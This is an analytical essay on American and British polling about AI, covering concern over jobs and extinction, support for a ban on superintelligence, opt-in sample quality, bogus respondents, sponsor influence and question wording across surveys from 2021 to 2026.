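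Blue Rose Research found in March 2026 that 52% of Americans were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. Anyone worried about losing a job to AI should be at least as worried about losing one for any reason, so the mention of AI seems to have produced some concern by itself.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll also found that an estimated 72% of people worried only a little or not at all from day to day about AI's negative effects. People who expected AI to do more harm than good overall tended to worry more. Expecting extinction was a weaker predictor of worry.

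But insincerity can't be the whole explanation. Concern about AI holds up much better than concern about aliens when people have to choose. In June 2025, 43% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and that August 16% put it among the three most likely causes. Climate change shows a similar gap between the two kinds of question. At most 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment in any month from October 2025 to July 2026, yet a third of Americans chose climate change as a likely cause of extinction, and few people would conclude that concern about the climate is fake.

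People can also want protection from a danger they rank low. In Britain, YouGov (2022) found that 30% considered a pandemic one of the most likely causes of human extinction, only slightly more than the 27% in 2016. Yet 84% wanted the government to have contingency plans for one, 11 points more than before Covid. People may likewise support limits on superintelligence as a precaution they want someone else to handle.

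### Powerless, or just far away?

People may set the subject aside because they feel they can't affect it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, at least 31% of Americans opposed building superhuman AI now but expected somebody to develop it anyway. Blue Rose Research found in December 2025 that 64% thought the country was rigged for the elite. Rethink Priorities has suggested that people think more about job losses than extinction partly because they have more control over job losses. They can retrain for another job, for example.

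There is little direct evidence that feeling powerless keeps people from naming AI as a top concern. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud. Most often, they responded to job losses with fear. Some called for regulation, and a smaller share were resigned to a process they saw as too far along to stop. People also name other problems that they have little power to change. The most common answer to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem is the government itself, which most of those respondents can do very little about between elections.

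How distant a danger seems explains more about how much it matters to people. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, an estimated 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. People treat job losses in the same way. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of people in work were very or fairly worried about their own current job. Among those not yet retired, 35% were worried about their future careers.

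If people rank an issue low because the danger seems distant, events that bring it closer should raise it quickly, as happened with nuclear war. In January 2022, 43% of Britons thought nuclear war was one of the most likely causes of human extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, YouGov found that 61% did, while the figures for every other cause barely changed. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, expects something similar with AI and compares it to abortion. He argues that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

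Covid killed millions of people but barely moved pandemics up the British ranking, perhaps because it showed people that humanity survives pandemics. An AI disaster that killed thousands could likewise make people want more precautions without convincing them that everyone might die.

### The rent comes first

The remaining explanation is that concern about immediate costs leaves people little attention for long-term dangers. In Blue Rose Research's December survey, 61% of Americans said their lives had become less affordable over the past year. Given a choice between two kinds of change, 65% most wanted changes to basic economic needs, such as healthcare and groceries. Among voters, 46% named the cost of living as one of their two main issues.

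In Gallup's monthly figures, people didn't mention technology more often when economic worries eased, as we would expect if those worries alone were crowding AI out. The share naming any economic problem ranged from 24% in October 2025 to 37% in May 2026, and the share naming technology was below 0.5% in both months. In the two months of that series when technology reached 1%, economic worries were fairly high, at 35% and 32%. This is weak evidence, because Gallup rounds its figures and other urgent subjects can take the economy's place. In February 2026, for example, economic mentions fell to 25%, but 20% of people named immigration.

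Distance and immediate costs probably work together, and either would make AI matter to voters when it affects their own bills, work or neighbourhood. Some evidence suggests it already does. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI has gone furthest. In Echelon Insights' survey, only 4% counted AI among the two biggest issues, but 62% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and 44% of them chose the most negative answer.

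The 44% who were strongly opposed are a share of all voters surveyed, and they make up about seven in ten opponents. Slightly fewer voters, 57%, opposed a nuclear power plant. Most voters also believed that data centres strain the local power grid and use too much water. A politician could address all of these complaints without doing anything about superintelligence.

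## How far can the samples and the sponsors be trusted?

The samples are good enough to show that most people wanted restraint on superintelligence. They are much less reliable for measuring small groups and extreme opinions. The sponsors appear to have reported their figures honestly, but they chose the questions and sometimes overstated what the answers showed. None of the main polls on a ban used a panel built entirely by random selection, which would have been the best check on the samples.

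### Who ends up in the sample

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel that Pew Research Center recruits by random selection. Pew writes to randomly chosen addresses, encloses a small incentive and asks for the adult with the next birthday to respond. Only 11% answer the recruitment survey. Of those Pew then invites, 73% join the panel, and by June 2025 about a third of the joiners were still active. Pew puts the overall response rate for its June survey on AI at 3%. The people who responded may well differ from the 97% who didn't, but none of them joined the panel by looking for surveys to take.

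The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) bought its sample from Cint Exchange, a marketplace that sells access to opt-in panels. YouGov runs its own opt-in panel and picks members who resemble a random sample from a Census Bureau survey. Verasight recruits some members through random addresses and random text messages, and others through online targeting.

The Future of Life Institute's poll is the hardest to judge. Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel, and states that "all respondents were randomly selected". Its report doesn't name the panel, the source of the phone numbers, the number of respondents reached each way, or the traits used for weighting. If the panel was opt-in, a random draw from it would be a random sample only of people who had chosen to join.

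| Pollster | Traits used in weighting | Sample | Published margin | Random sample with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues (Pew), June 2025 | Age, sex, race, education, region, party, 2024 vote, religion, internet use, volunteering and others | 5,023 | 1.6 points | about 3,750 |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Not stated | 2,000 | 2.2 points | about 2,000 |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Age, race, sex, income, education, region, metropolitan status | 1,509 | 3.1 points | about 1,000 |
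| YouGov's *Emerging Technology*, apparently 2023 | Age, gender, race, education, past vote and turnout, earlier party identification, voter registration | 1,113 | 3.9 points | about 650 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Age, gender, race, education, 2024 vote | 1,007 | 4.2 points | about 540 |

The last column, calculated from the published margins, shows how uneven weights reduce a poll's precision. Statisticians estimate this loss by dividing the sample size by 1 + *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights when their average is 1. YouGov reports an *s* of 0.851, so its sample of 1,113 people was about as precise as a random sample of 646, which gives the published margin of 3.9 points. Bryson Gillette's margin is smaller than AIPI's partly because it leaves out this loss.

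### What weighting can't repair

Pollsters can weight a sample to correct for any trait whose true share of the population is known. AIPI weighted by 2024 vote, so a surplus of Kamala Harris's voters wouldn't have tilted its results. Verasight didn't weight by party or vote, but this probably had little effect on its measure of support for a pause on superintelligence, since the Future of Life Institute's poll found that opponents of superhuman AI were politically typical.

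Leaving out internet use could matter more. People who sign up for online surveys probably spend more time online than most people, yet YouGov, Verasight and AIPI don't list internet use among the traits they weight by. In Pew's survey, 62% of people who seldom interacted with AI were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 42% of those who interacted with it several times a day or more. An online sample with too many heavy users of AI would therefore tend to understate the public's concern rather than exaggerate it.

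Weighting can also magnify a bad answer. The largest weight in YouGov's survey was about 6.5, nearly a hundred times the smallest. If a respondent with that weight lies about their age or clicks at random, the error counts about six and a half times.

### People who answer "yes" to anything

Some people take opt-in surveys purely for the reward and answer as fast as they can. Pew calls them bogus respondents, and has been studying them at least since Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), which compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. (Pew runs a rival kind of panel, so it has an interest in the answer, though it publishes its methods in detail.)

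In the best-known example, a December 2023 poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) attributes the poll to The Economist and YouGov. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, it got 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). In an earlier experiment with an opt-in sample, 12% of under-30s and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew suspects that bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions.

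*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) is the newest test and the most relevant here, because its sample came from the marketplace run by Cint, which also supplied respondents to AIPI. Mercer surveyed 11,114 people in November 2024 and included four checks for bogus answers. 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. 18% failed at least one check.

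Mercer also found that 7% of the sample answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. On average, an answer gained 7 points when it was listed first instead of last, so a pollster who always listed the preferred answer first could add a few points to it compared with varying the order. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of habitual "yes" respondents from 7% to 1% and the order effect from 7 points to 3.

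AIPI gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks rather than excluding them, and its report doesn't describe the checks. Mercer warns that many common attention checks miss most bogus respondents and confuse some honest ones.

### Which results could bogus answers overturn?

Bogus answers distort rare opinions far more than common ones. Suppose 3% of genuine respondents hold an extreme view, and half of the bogus respondents claim to hold it. If 18% of the sample is bogus, the poll will report about 11%, nearly four times the true share. If the true share is 60%, the same bogus answers will lower the reported share to 58%.

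Reversing this calculation estimates how genuine respondents answered the 2025 polls. For each answer, we subtract the percentage of the sample that was bogus and gave that answer from the published percentage, then divide by the 82% of the sample that was genuine. The table uses Mercer's 18% bogus rate for every poll, which is probably too high for a pollster who screens respondents.

| Published result | Published | Genuine share if half of bogus respondents chose it | Genuine share if all of them did |
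|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on AI that outperforms humans (Verasight) | 67% | 71% | 60% |
| No superhuman AI, ever or until safe (Bryson Gillette) | 64% | 67% | 56% |
| Prohibit smarter-than-human AI (ControlAI) | 60% | 62% | 51% |
| AI likely to destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov) | 53% | 54% | 43% |
| AI very likely to destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov) | 20% | 13% | 2% |

Support for stopping superintelligence would still be a majority even if every bogus respondent had backed it, though only barely in ControlAI's poll. The prediction that AI will destroy humanity would lose its majority under the same assumption. The 20% figure for people who called that outcome "very likely" is the most vulnerable to bogus answers, because a fairly small number of careless respondents could account for much of it. The last column is very pessimistic, since people who click at random would spread their answers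 across all the options.

Other researchers also trust opt-in polls more for some purposes than others. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on 29,937 interviews from six online samples in 2021, three of each type. But Pew's *Q&A* on threats to polling says the two types can give similar results when the question is simply what all adults think about a topic. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, concluded in 2013 that samples without random selection had often done well in election polling, but that the evidence was "less clear in other domains".

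Results for young people deserve the least trust. In AIPI's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. On Pew's panel, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 9 points, at 47% and 56%. Careless respondents who claim to be young and pick optimistic answers would make AIPI's gap wider. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the year between the surveys, AIPI's restriction to likely voters, or its different answer options might also explain the difference.

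The Future of Life Institute's poll has a similar warning sign in the group that scored low on its test of AI knowledge. Anyone who clicked through the test at random would probably have been in this group. The group was relatively young and 23% Hispanic, and support for both an immediate pause and unrestricted development was unusually high in it. If some of its members were bogus respondents, part of the apparent difference between knowledgeable and ignorant respondents is really a difference between careful and careless ones.

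YouGov has had trouble with a survey in Britain too. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, used YouGov data to claim that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12% of people since 2018. The society withdrew its report after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 survey, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that YouGov will repeat the survey with tighter controls. ControlAI's YouGov survey took place in January 2025, soon after the flawed one. Nothing suggests that it had the same fault, and fraud on that scale would distort a 60% majority much less than it distorted the small share of churchgoers.

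### A poll that anyone could join

Opt-in pollsters at least decide whom to invite and weight the answers. On 5 September 2025 the science news site Live Science simply asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Its article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that, after 1,787 responses, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards, while 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks and 5% thought AI would never get that far.

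The 1,787 respondents were Live Science readers who chose to answer, so the 46% doesn't have the 2.3-point margin of error it would have in a random sample of that size. They were visiting a science site and cared enough about the AI question to answer it. A reader with no opinion could skip it, whereas a panel member has to choose an answer to finish the survey and collect the reward. The 76% who wanted to stop or delay AI therefore can't be compared with the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll. More responses wouldn't have helped, because they would also have come from Live Science readers who chose to answer.

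The most popular answer in the poll was to stop now, but according to the article's headline, readers think it's too late to stop AI. That claim comes from the comments under the poll, where an even smaller group of people volunteered their views.

### What the sponsors control

An advocacy group can get a majority without fabricating data. It can choose a proposal that is hard to oppose, describe the subject in its own terms, publish only the results it likes, and write a headline that slightly overstates them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that surveys outside academia often skip the more rigorous parts of opinion research.

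There is some evidence for each of these suspicions. AIPI wrote its own questionnaire and had only its own staff review it. The Future of Life Institute hired Bryson Gillette, a firm whose clients include advocacy groups and political campaigns. On its page for prospective clients, *From Insight to Impact Without the Handoff*, the firm offers "precise numbers you can take to media, coalition partners, or policymakers" and says its findings go straight into clients' messages and advertising. It also promises an honest account of a client's weaknesses, which a campaign needs to avoid wasting money, but the client can choose to publish only its strengths.

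Outsiders can rarely tell what a sponsor has held back. ControlAI published the share in favour of each measure but not the share opposed. YouGov notes that it didn't report 78 questions from its *Emerging Technology* survey. Most of these probably belonged to other clients, who often share a questionnaire, but readers can't check.

The sponsors' summaries of their results are easier to check. In one heading of its report, AIPI claims that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". But in the same report, 61% of Republicans supported government-led safety standards and 49% supported coordinating standards with allies. The chart under the heading leaves both out. The Future of Life Institute also described its 64% figure loosely in its press release and on its website.

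After the churchgoing report collapsed, the Bible Society's chief executive, Paul Williams, blamed YouGov, saying it had failed to switch on important quality controls. David Voas, a sociologist of religion at University College London, held the society responsible as well, according to MinistryWatch, because the findings were "too good to be true". By the same standard, a campaign that sponsors an AI poll should be most suspicious of the number it most wants to publish.

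In its favour, AIPI publishes the full wording and results of its questions, so readers can catch the mistake about Republicans. It says that its wording is balanced and that it asks no questions designed to push an opinion. In 2023 it also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and it reports that the results were close. That is decent evidence that its sample wasn't peculiar, although both panels were opt-in. It doesn't show that the questions were fair, since a slanted question can get the same answer from two panels.

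The Future of Life Institute's poll was also more balanced than a campaign's poll might have been. Respondents rated 13 benefits and 12 risks across the two kinds of advanced AI. The institute's pollster published results that are awkward for its client, including the finding that 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. The institute has asked independent researchers to run more surveys of this kind.

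The strongest reply to doubts about the sponsors is that a pollster with no campaign to promote got much the same result. Verasight paid for its own survey and found 67% in favour of a pause. It presumably wanted publicity, but it had no obvious reason to prefer one answer. Quinnipiac University asked about regulation, a milder measure, in April 2025 and found that 69% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough. The Future of Life Institute cites that result in its own support. So the sponsors can't have manufactured the majority, but they did influence which version of restraint people were asked about and how the public heard about the answers.

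### Honest answers from people who hadn't decided

Even with a perfect sample and a disinterested sponsor, a poll can still collect pseudo-opinions, which are answers people make up on the spot. Only about half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents had thought about the long-term effects of AI with any frequency. Screening can't remove the other half, because they are answering in good faith.

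Dreksler and colleagues draw on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of attitudes to AI. They stress that results depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, whom they ask and when. They also separate what people think about AI from how they feel about it and what they do, and find that the vast majority of survey questions cover only what people think. Someone can believe that superintelligence should be illegal without feeling strongly about it or acting on the belief. That would fit the very low priority voters gave to AI.

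Their review also found a shortage of good tracking studies and of questions tested for reliability. Both would help show how firm people's opinions on a ban are. If a pollster asked the same people about a ban twice, a few months apart, those with firm opinions would mostly give the same answer, while those who had made up an opinion on the spot would often change theirs. The main polls on a ban in 2025 interviewed each person once, so their results can't show whether the majority was settled or formed while people were filling in the questionnaire.

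## What happened to general unease about AI over the same years?

General unease about AI rose sharply between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The main pollsters disagree about what happened next. From then until mid-2025, Pew Research Center found no change, Gallup found fewer people calling AI harmful, and YouGov found more people expecting it to be bad for society. Over the following year, Gallup's figure rose again, while Pew's hardly changed. None of their questions mentions extinction or superintelligence, so the results can serve as a baseline for testing the claim that campaigners made Americans more afraid of AI.

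### Four questions that pollsters repeated

- Pew asks a probability-based panel whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the answers since 2021.
- Gallup and Bentley University, a business university in Massachusetts, ask a probability-based panel once a year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts. The latest results are in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).
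- YouGov asks its opt-in panel whether the effects of AI on society will be positive, negative or neither. YouGov (2025) gives four readings up to June 2025. Two later ones come from YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and YouGov's *AI* (2026).
- Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, telephones random numbers and asks whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Interviewers offer no middle answer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the first results, and a 2026 report under the same title has the second.

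| Fieldwork | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Gallup and Bentley: more harm than good | YouGov: negative effects on society | Quinnipiac University: more harm in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | | | |
| December 2022 | 38% | | | |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | | |
| April–May 2024 | | 31% | | |
| August 2024 | 51% | | | |
| December 2024 | | | 34% | |
| March 2025 | | | 40% | |
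| April 2025 | | | 41% | 44% |
| May 2025 | | 31% | | |
| June 2025 | 50% | | 47% | |
| August 2025 | | | 45% | |
| January 2026 | | | 49% | |
| March–April 2026 | | | 46% | 55% |
| May 2026 | | 39% | | |
| June 2026 | 52% | | | |

Pew's 14-point jump is the largest change between two readings in the table. A change of wording didn't cause it. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, but it had switched to the present wording by December 2022, when the figure was only a point higher than in 2021. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before that survey, and the jump came as the public was getting to know it.

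Since then Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) puts the latest survey's margin of error at 1.8 points, so chance could easily produce differences this small. Pew didn't ask the question between June 2025 and June 2026, though, so its figures would miss any temporary change in that period.

The other large changes are also too big to be chance. YouGov's margin of error is about 4 points for each survey, so two readings have to differ by about 5.5 points for the change to be statistically significant. The rise from December 2024 to June 2025 was 13 points, but no two readings from June 2025 onwards differ by more than 4. Quinnipiac's rise of 11 points is still a clear 8 points among people who gave an opinion, and it is smaller on that measure because the share who gave none fell from 18% to 11%.

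### What does a middle answer do?

In the spring of 2025, Quinnipiac and Gallup polled random samples a month apart on whether AI does more harm or more good. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44% said "more harm", compared with 31% in Gallup's. But Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 57% did (Gallup, 2025).

Comparing the two polls gives a rough idea of what people in Gallup's middle group would say if they had to choose. In 2025, Gallup found 12% saying "more good", while Quinnipiac found 38%, with 18% giving no opinion. If the two samples held the same views, Gallup's middle 57% would split into 26% for more good, 13% for more harm and 18% without an opinion. In 2026, the middle 52% would split into 25%, 16% and 11%. By this estimate, the middle group leaned towards good by two to one in 2025 and by a smaller margin in 2026.

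The estimate is rough because Gallup asked about AI's overall effect and Quinnipiac asked about its effect on daily life. People tend to expect better for themselves than for everyone else. When YouGov asked the same sample about both society and their own lives in spring 2026, 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected them in their own lives. So a Quinnipiac question about society might have found more than 44% expecting harm.

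Two YouGov surveys from March and April 2026 come closer to a test. YouGov (2026) reports that 27% chose "equally positive and negative" in the first survey. The second offered "neither positive nor negative" instead, and 17% chose it. The negative share was almost the same in both, at 47% and 46%, but the positive share was 16% in the first and 31% in the second. The "equally" option seems to have drawn people who would otherwise have given a mildly positive answer, but not people who would have given a negative one. The surveys also labelled the other answers differently ("mostly positive" in one, "somewhat positive" in the other), which may explain some of the gap.

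Offering a middle answer therefore has a large effect on how optimistic a poll looks. It can't explain why Pew and Gallup diverged after 2023, since both offered one throughout. According to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points in a year. Most of that shift went to the middle answer, which grew from 50% to 56%. Pew's middle answer grew only from 36% to 38%.

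### Being concerned and seeing harm

A more promising explanation is that Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks them to judge whether it is harmful. Someone who finds a chatbot useful and has seen no harm from it can still feel nervous about where the technology is going. As people got used to AI in 2023 and 2024, some may have stopped calling it harmful without becoming any less nervous.

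The age patterns suggest that the Pew and Gallup questions didn't measure the same mood. In Pew's June 2025 survey, the oldest respondents were more concerned than the youngest. But a month earlier, Gallup found that older people were generally less worried than younger ones about AI's total impact, and that 36% of those under 30 saw more harm than good, compared with 31% of all adults.

Question wording affects results even when the pollster and panel stay the same. In a YouGov survey that began on 8 August 2025, 45% of respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society. When YouGov asked on 14–16 August whether AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits, 36% said they did. The share without an answer rose from 6% in the first survey to 19% in the second, perhaps because weighing benefits against drawbacks is harder than predicting a good or bad effect. The second question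 also came later in its questionnaire, but wording is the more likely cause of most of the nine-point gap. Gallup's figure fell by the same amount between 2023 and 2024.

The tense of the question also affects the answers. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI will have a positive or negative impact* reports that in late 2024, 28% thought AI's effect on society so far had been negative. At about the same time, 34% expected its future effects to be negative. Gallup asks what AI "does", so its polling probably captures fears about the future less well than YouGov's.

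Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, which hides how many feel both. Quinnipiac asked about each separately in March 2026 and found that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Because the questions differ, sound polls can put the share of Americans "concerned about AI" at either 52% or 80%.

Answers vary even more when polls ask about particular subjects. A survey that Gallup reported in January 2025 found 72% expecting AI to have a negative effect on the spread of false information and 60% on job opportunities. Both figures are around twice the 31% who saw more harm than good that spring. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 54% expected more harm than good in education but only 24% expected it in medical advances. A year later, Quinnipiac asked about "health care", and 45% expected more harm than good. The 24% and 45% are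 not directly comparable, because health care covers much more than medical advances, including insurers' decisions, which most people in the 2025 poll didn't want AI to make. Quinnipiac leaves the health care question out of its trend tables.

Nobody can yet check whether concern about AI and perceived harm from it diverged after 2023, because no survey has repeatedly asked about both over several years. Quinnipiac asked about both in 2026 but only about harm in 2025.

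### Does the type of panel explain it?

YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, found the steepest rise in unease in the first half of 2025. Quinnipiac, which selected people at random, also found a large increase between April 2025 and March 2026, so the general rise isn't an artefact of unreliable respondents in opt-in panels.

The type of panel used may affect how negative the results are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked its own panel in June and July 2026 what AI's impact on the United States would be over ten years. It found that 39% expected a negative impact, 35% an equally positive and negative one, and 18% a positive one. Annenberg's panel, like Gallup's, is probability-based, and its 39% matches Gallup's figure for May. The negative share was seven or eight points higher in YouGov's two spring surveys.

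If opt-in panels have too many heavy users of AI, who tend to worry less about it, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps YouGov's weighting corrects for this, or perhaps the differences in wording have a larger effect. To find out, a pollster would have to ask both kinds of panel the same question in the same week.

Neither kind of panel explains the original disagreement, because Pew and Gallup both recruit at random.

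### When the pollsters asked

Field dates explain more of it. YouGov describes a steady increase from December 2024, but it had also asked the question in March 2024. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) records that 29% then expected positive effects and 18% expected neither positive nor negative effects, which left 53% who were either negative or unsure. From April 2025 onwards, about 6% to 11% were unsure. If the share was similar in March 2024, at least 42% were already negative, more than in March or April 2025.

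December's negative share of 34% was probably a low point, and part of the rise that followed was a return to an earlier level. More people may have been unsure in 2024, when AI was newer to them, but 19% would have to have been unsure to bring the negative share down to 34%.

YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) found that 36% expected positive effects from AI in April 2025, up seven points from March 2024. This rise fits Gallup's finding that attitudes had improved since 2023. The contradiction between the two pollsters comes largely from starting YouGov's series in December.

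Gallup also stopped interviewing on 12 May 2025, before YouGov's figure rose from 41% to 47%, and didn't ask again for a year. From spring 2025 to spring 2026, the share of people who saw or expected harm from AI rose by 8 points in Gallup's surveys, 11 in Quinnipiac's and 5 in YouGov's. Pew's figure rose by 2 points from June to June. The YouGov and Pew changes could be due to chance, but all four figures rose.

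Between March and June 2025, YouGov found that the share of respondents who were "very concerned" rose by exactly five points on each of four subjects: dependence on technology, loss of human creativity, deepfakes, and less time spent face to face. Concern about extinction rose by a similar amount. A single event is unlikely to have raised all of these equally. A general rise in pessimism would explain this, and so would a June sample that happened to contain more pessimists, though the similar result in August makes an unusual sample less likely.

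### Who changed their minds

Pew's and Gallup's results differ much less for adults under 30. The table shows those results, followed by estimates for adults 30 and older, which assume that a fifth of adults are under 30.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30: more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Under 30: more harm than good (Gallup) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
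| 30 and over: more concerned than excited (estimate) | about 55% | about 54% | about 51% | about 51% |
| 30 and over: more harm than good (estimate) | about 43% | about 32% | about 30% | about 37% |

Among people under 30, both series fell by 3 points, then rose by 8 or 9, then rose again by 8 or 11, even though they came from different questions and different panels. The series differ almost entirely among people aged 30 and over, who became much less likely to call AI harmful after 2023 but only slightly less likely to feel concerned about it.

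Pew's total stayed flat, but concern moved in opposite directions in two age groups. It grew among the young and fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026 among people aged 50 to 64.

In Quinnipiac's surveys, the increase in pessimism about AI came mainly from groups that had been more hopeful. Between 2025 and 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 37% to 55% among people with household incomes between $100,000 and $200,000, and from 36% to 50% among white-collar workers. It barely changed among people with household incomes under $50,000, going from 59% to 60%. These subgroups are small, so the exact size of the changes is uncertain. People also used AI more as they became more negative about it, with the share using it to research topics they were curious about rising from 37% to 51%.

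### Fear for jobs

All the pollsters with comparable figures found growing pessimism about jobs by 2026.

| Pollster | Period the question covers | Expect fewer jobs, earlier | Expect fewer jobs, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup and Bentley | Next 10 years | 73% (May 2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | None given | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

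Young people's views again changed most. The share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points in Pew's surveys and 13 points in Gallup's. Among people born in 1997 or later, it rose by 20 points in Quinnipiac's surveys.

Pew found this increase while its general measure of concern went from 51% to 52%. Both results can be true because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2024 can't move further on Pew's scale, even if they grow more afraid for their job. YouGov's scale shows a little more because it counts "very negative" answers separately. Between August 2025 and January 2026, those answers rose from 20% to 27%, while the negative total rose by only 4 points.

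Job fears probably didn't cause the souring of opinion on AI that YouGov found in early 2025. Among workers, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in spring 2026. Concern about losing one's own job or having hours cut was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025. Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked a narrower question about AI making one's job obsolete, found that 24% were at least somewhat concerned in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026.

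### Wanting rules without feeling worse

Support for regulation did not rise and fall with unease about AI. In Gallup's polling, the share of people who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell. Yet in 2025, 80% chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which suggests that unease was not the only reason people wanted rules.

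Trust slipped to 27% in 2026, and unease grew. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, a change barely larger than chance could produce. The share expecting AI to do harm in their daily lives rose more than twice as much. Most people who wanted more regulation in 2026 had probably wanted it the year before, including many who thought AI did as much good as harm.

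## Did fear of extinction or support for a ban rise in 2025?

Fear of extinction probably rose in the first half of 2025, but only to about its late 2023 level. It is unclear whether support for a ban rose, because no pollster appears to have asked the same question about banning superintelligence twice during the year. Polls from September and October 2026 found a great deal of worry, but hardly any of their results can be compared with results from 2025.

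### One question since 2023

Comparable figures over time are scarce. Our World in Data, a British publisher of long-run statistics, writes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover only a single point in time. The best exception on extinction is from YouGov, which has asked at least seven times since 2023 how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) has the first results, and YouGov published another set in November 2023. MarketingProfs gives the total for December 2024. The most detailed results are for March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). A blank cell in the table means that the survey's summary didn't include that figure.

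| Fieldwork | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% | | |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% | 47% | 11% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | | | 36% | | |
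| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% | 49% | 15% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% | | |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

The wording hardly changed, but two of the 2023 surveys covered all adults, while the rest covered only citizens. This difference matters little because there are so few non-citizens. If they made up 8% of adults and 60% of them were concerned, compared with 43% of citizens, including them would raise the overall share who were concerned by only 1.4 points.

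The questions asked before the one about concern also changed. On 3 April 2023, people had just read a question about a six-month pause that warned of risks to humanity, which could have made them more likely to say they were concerned. In its second survey that month, YouGov moved the pause question later and skipped the question about concern for the 10% who thought AI couldn't possibly end humanity. The total who said they were concerned was again 46%. Another survey company, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar results.

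By March 2025 the question about extinction came last of the ten that YouGov published, after a list of 15 other possible harms from AI. In spring 2026 it came last of 30, after questions about conscious AI and whether people would trust the military's AI with decisions about deadly force. Thinking about AI making those decisions may make respondents more likely to worry about extinction, so the change in preceding questions could explain a small rise between the two surveys.

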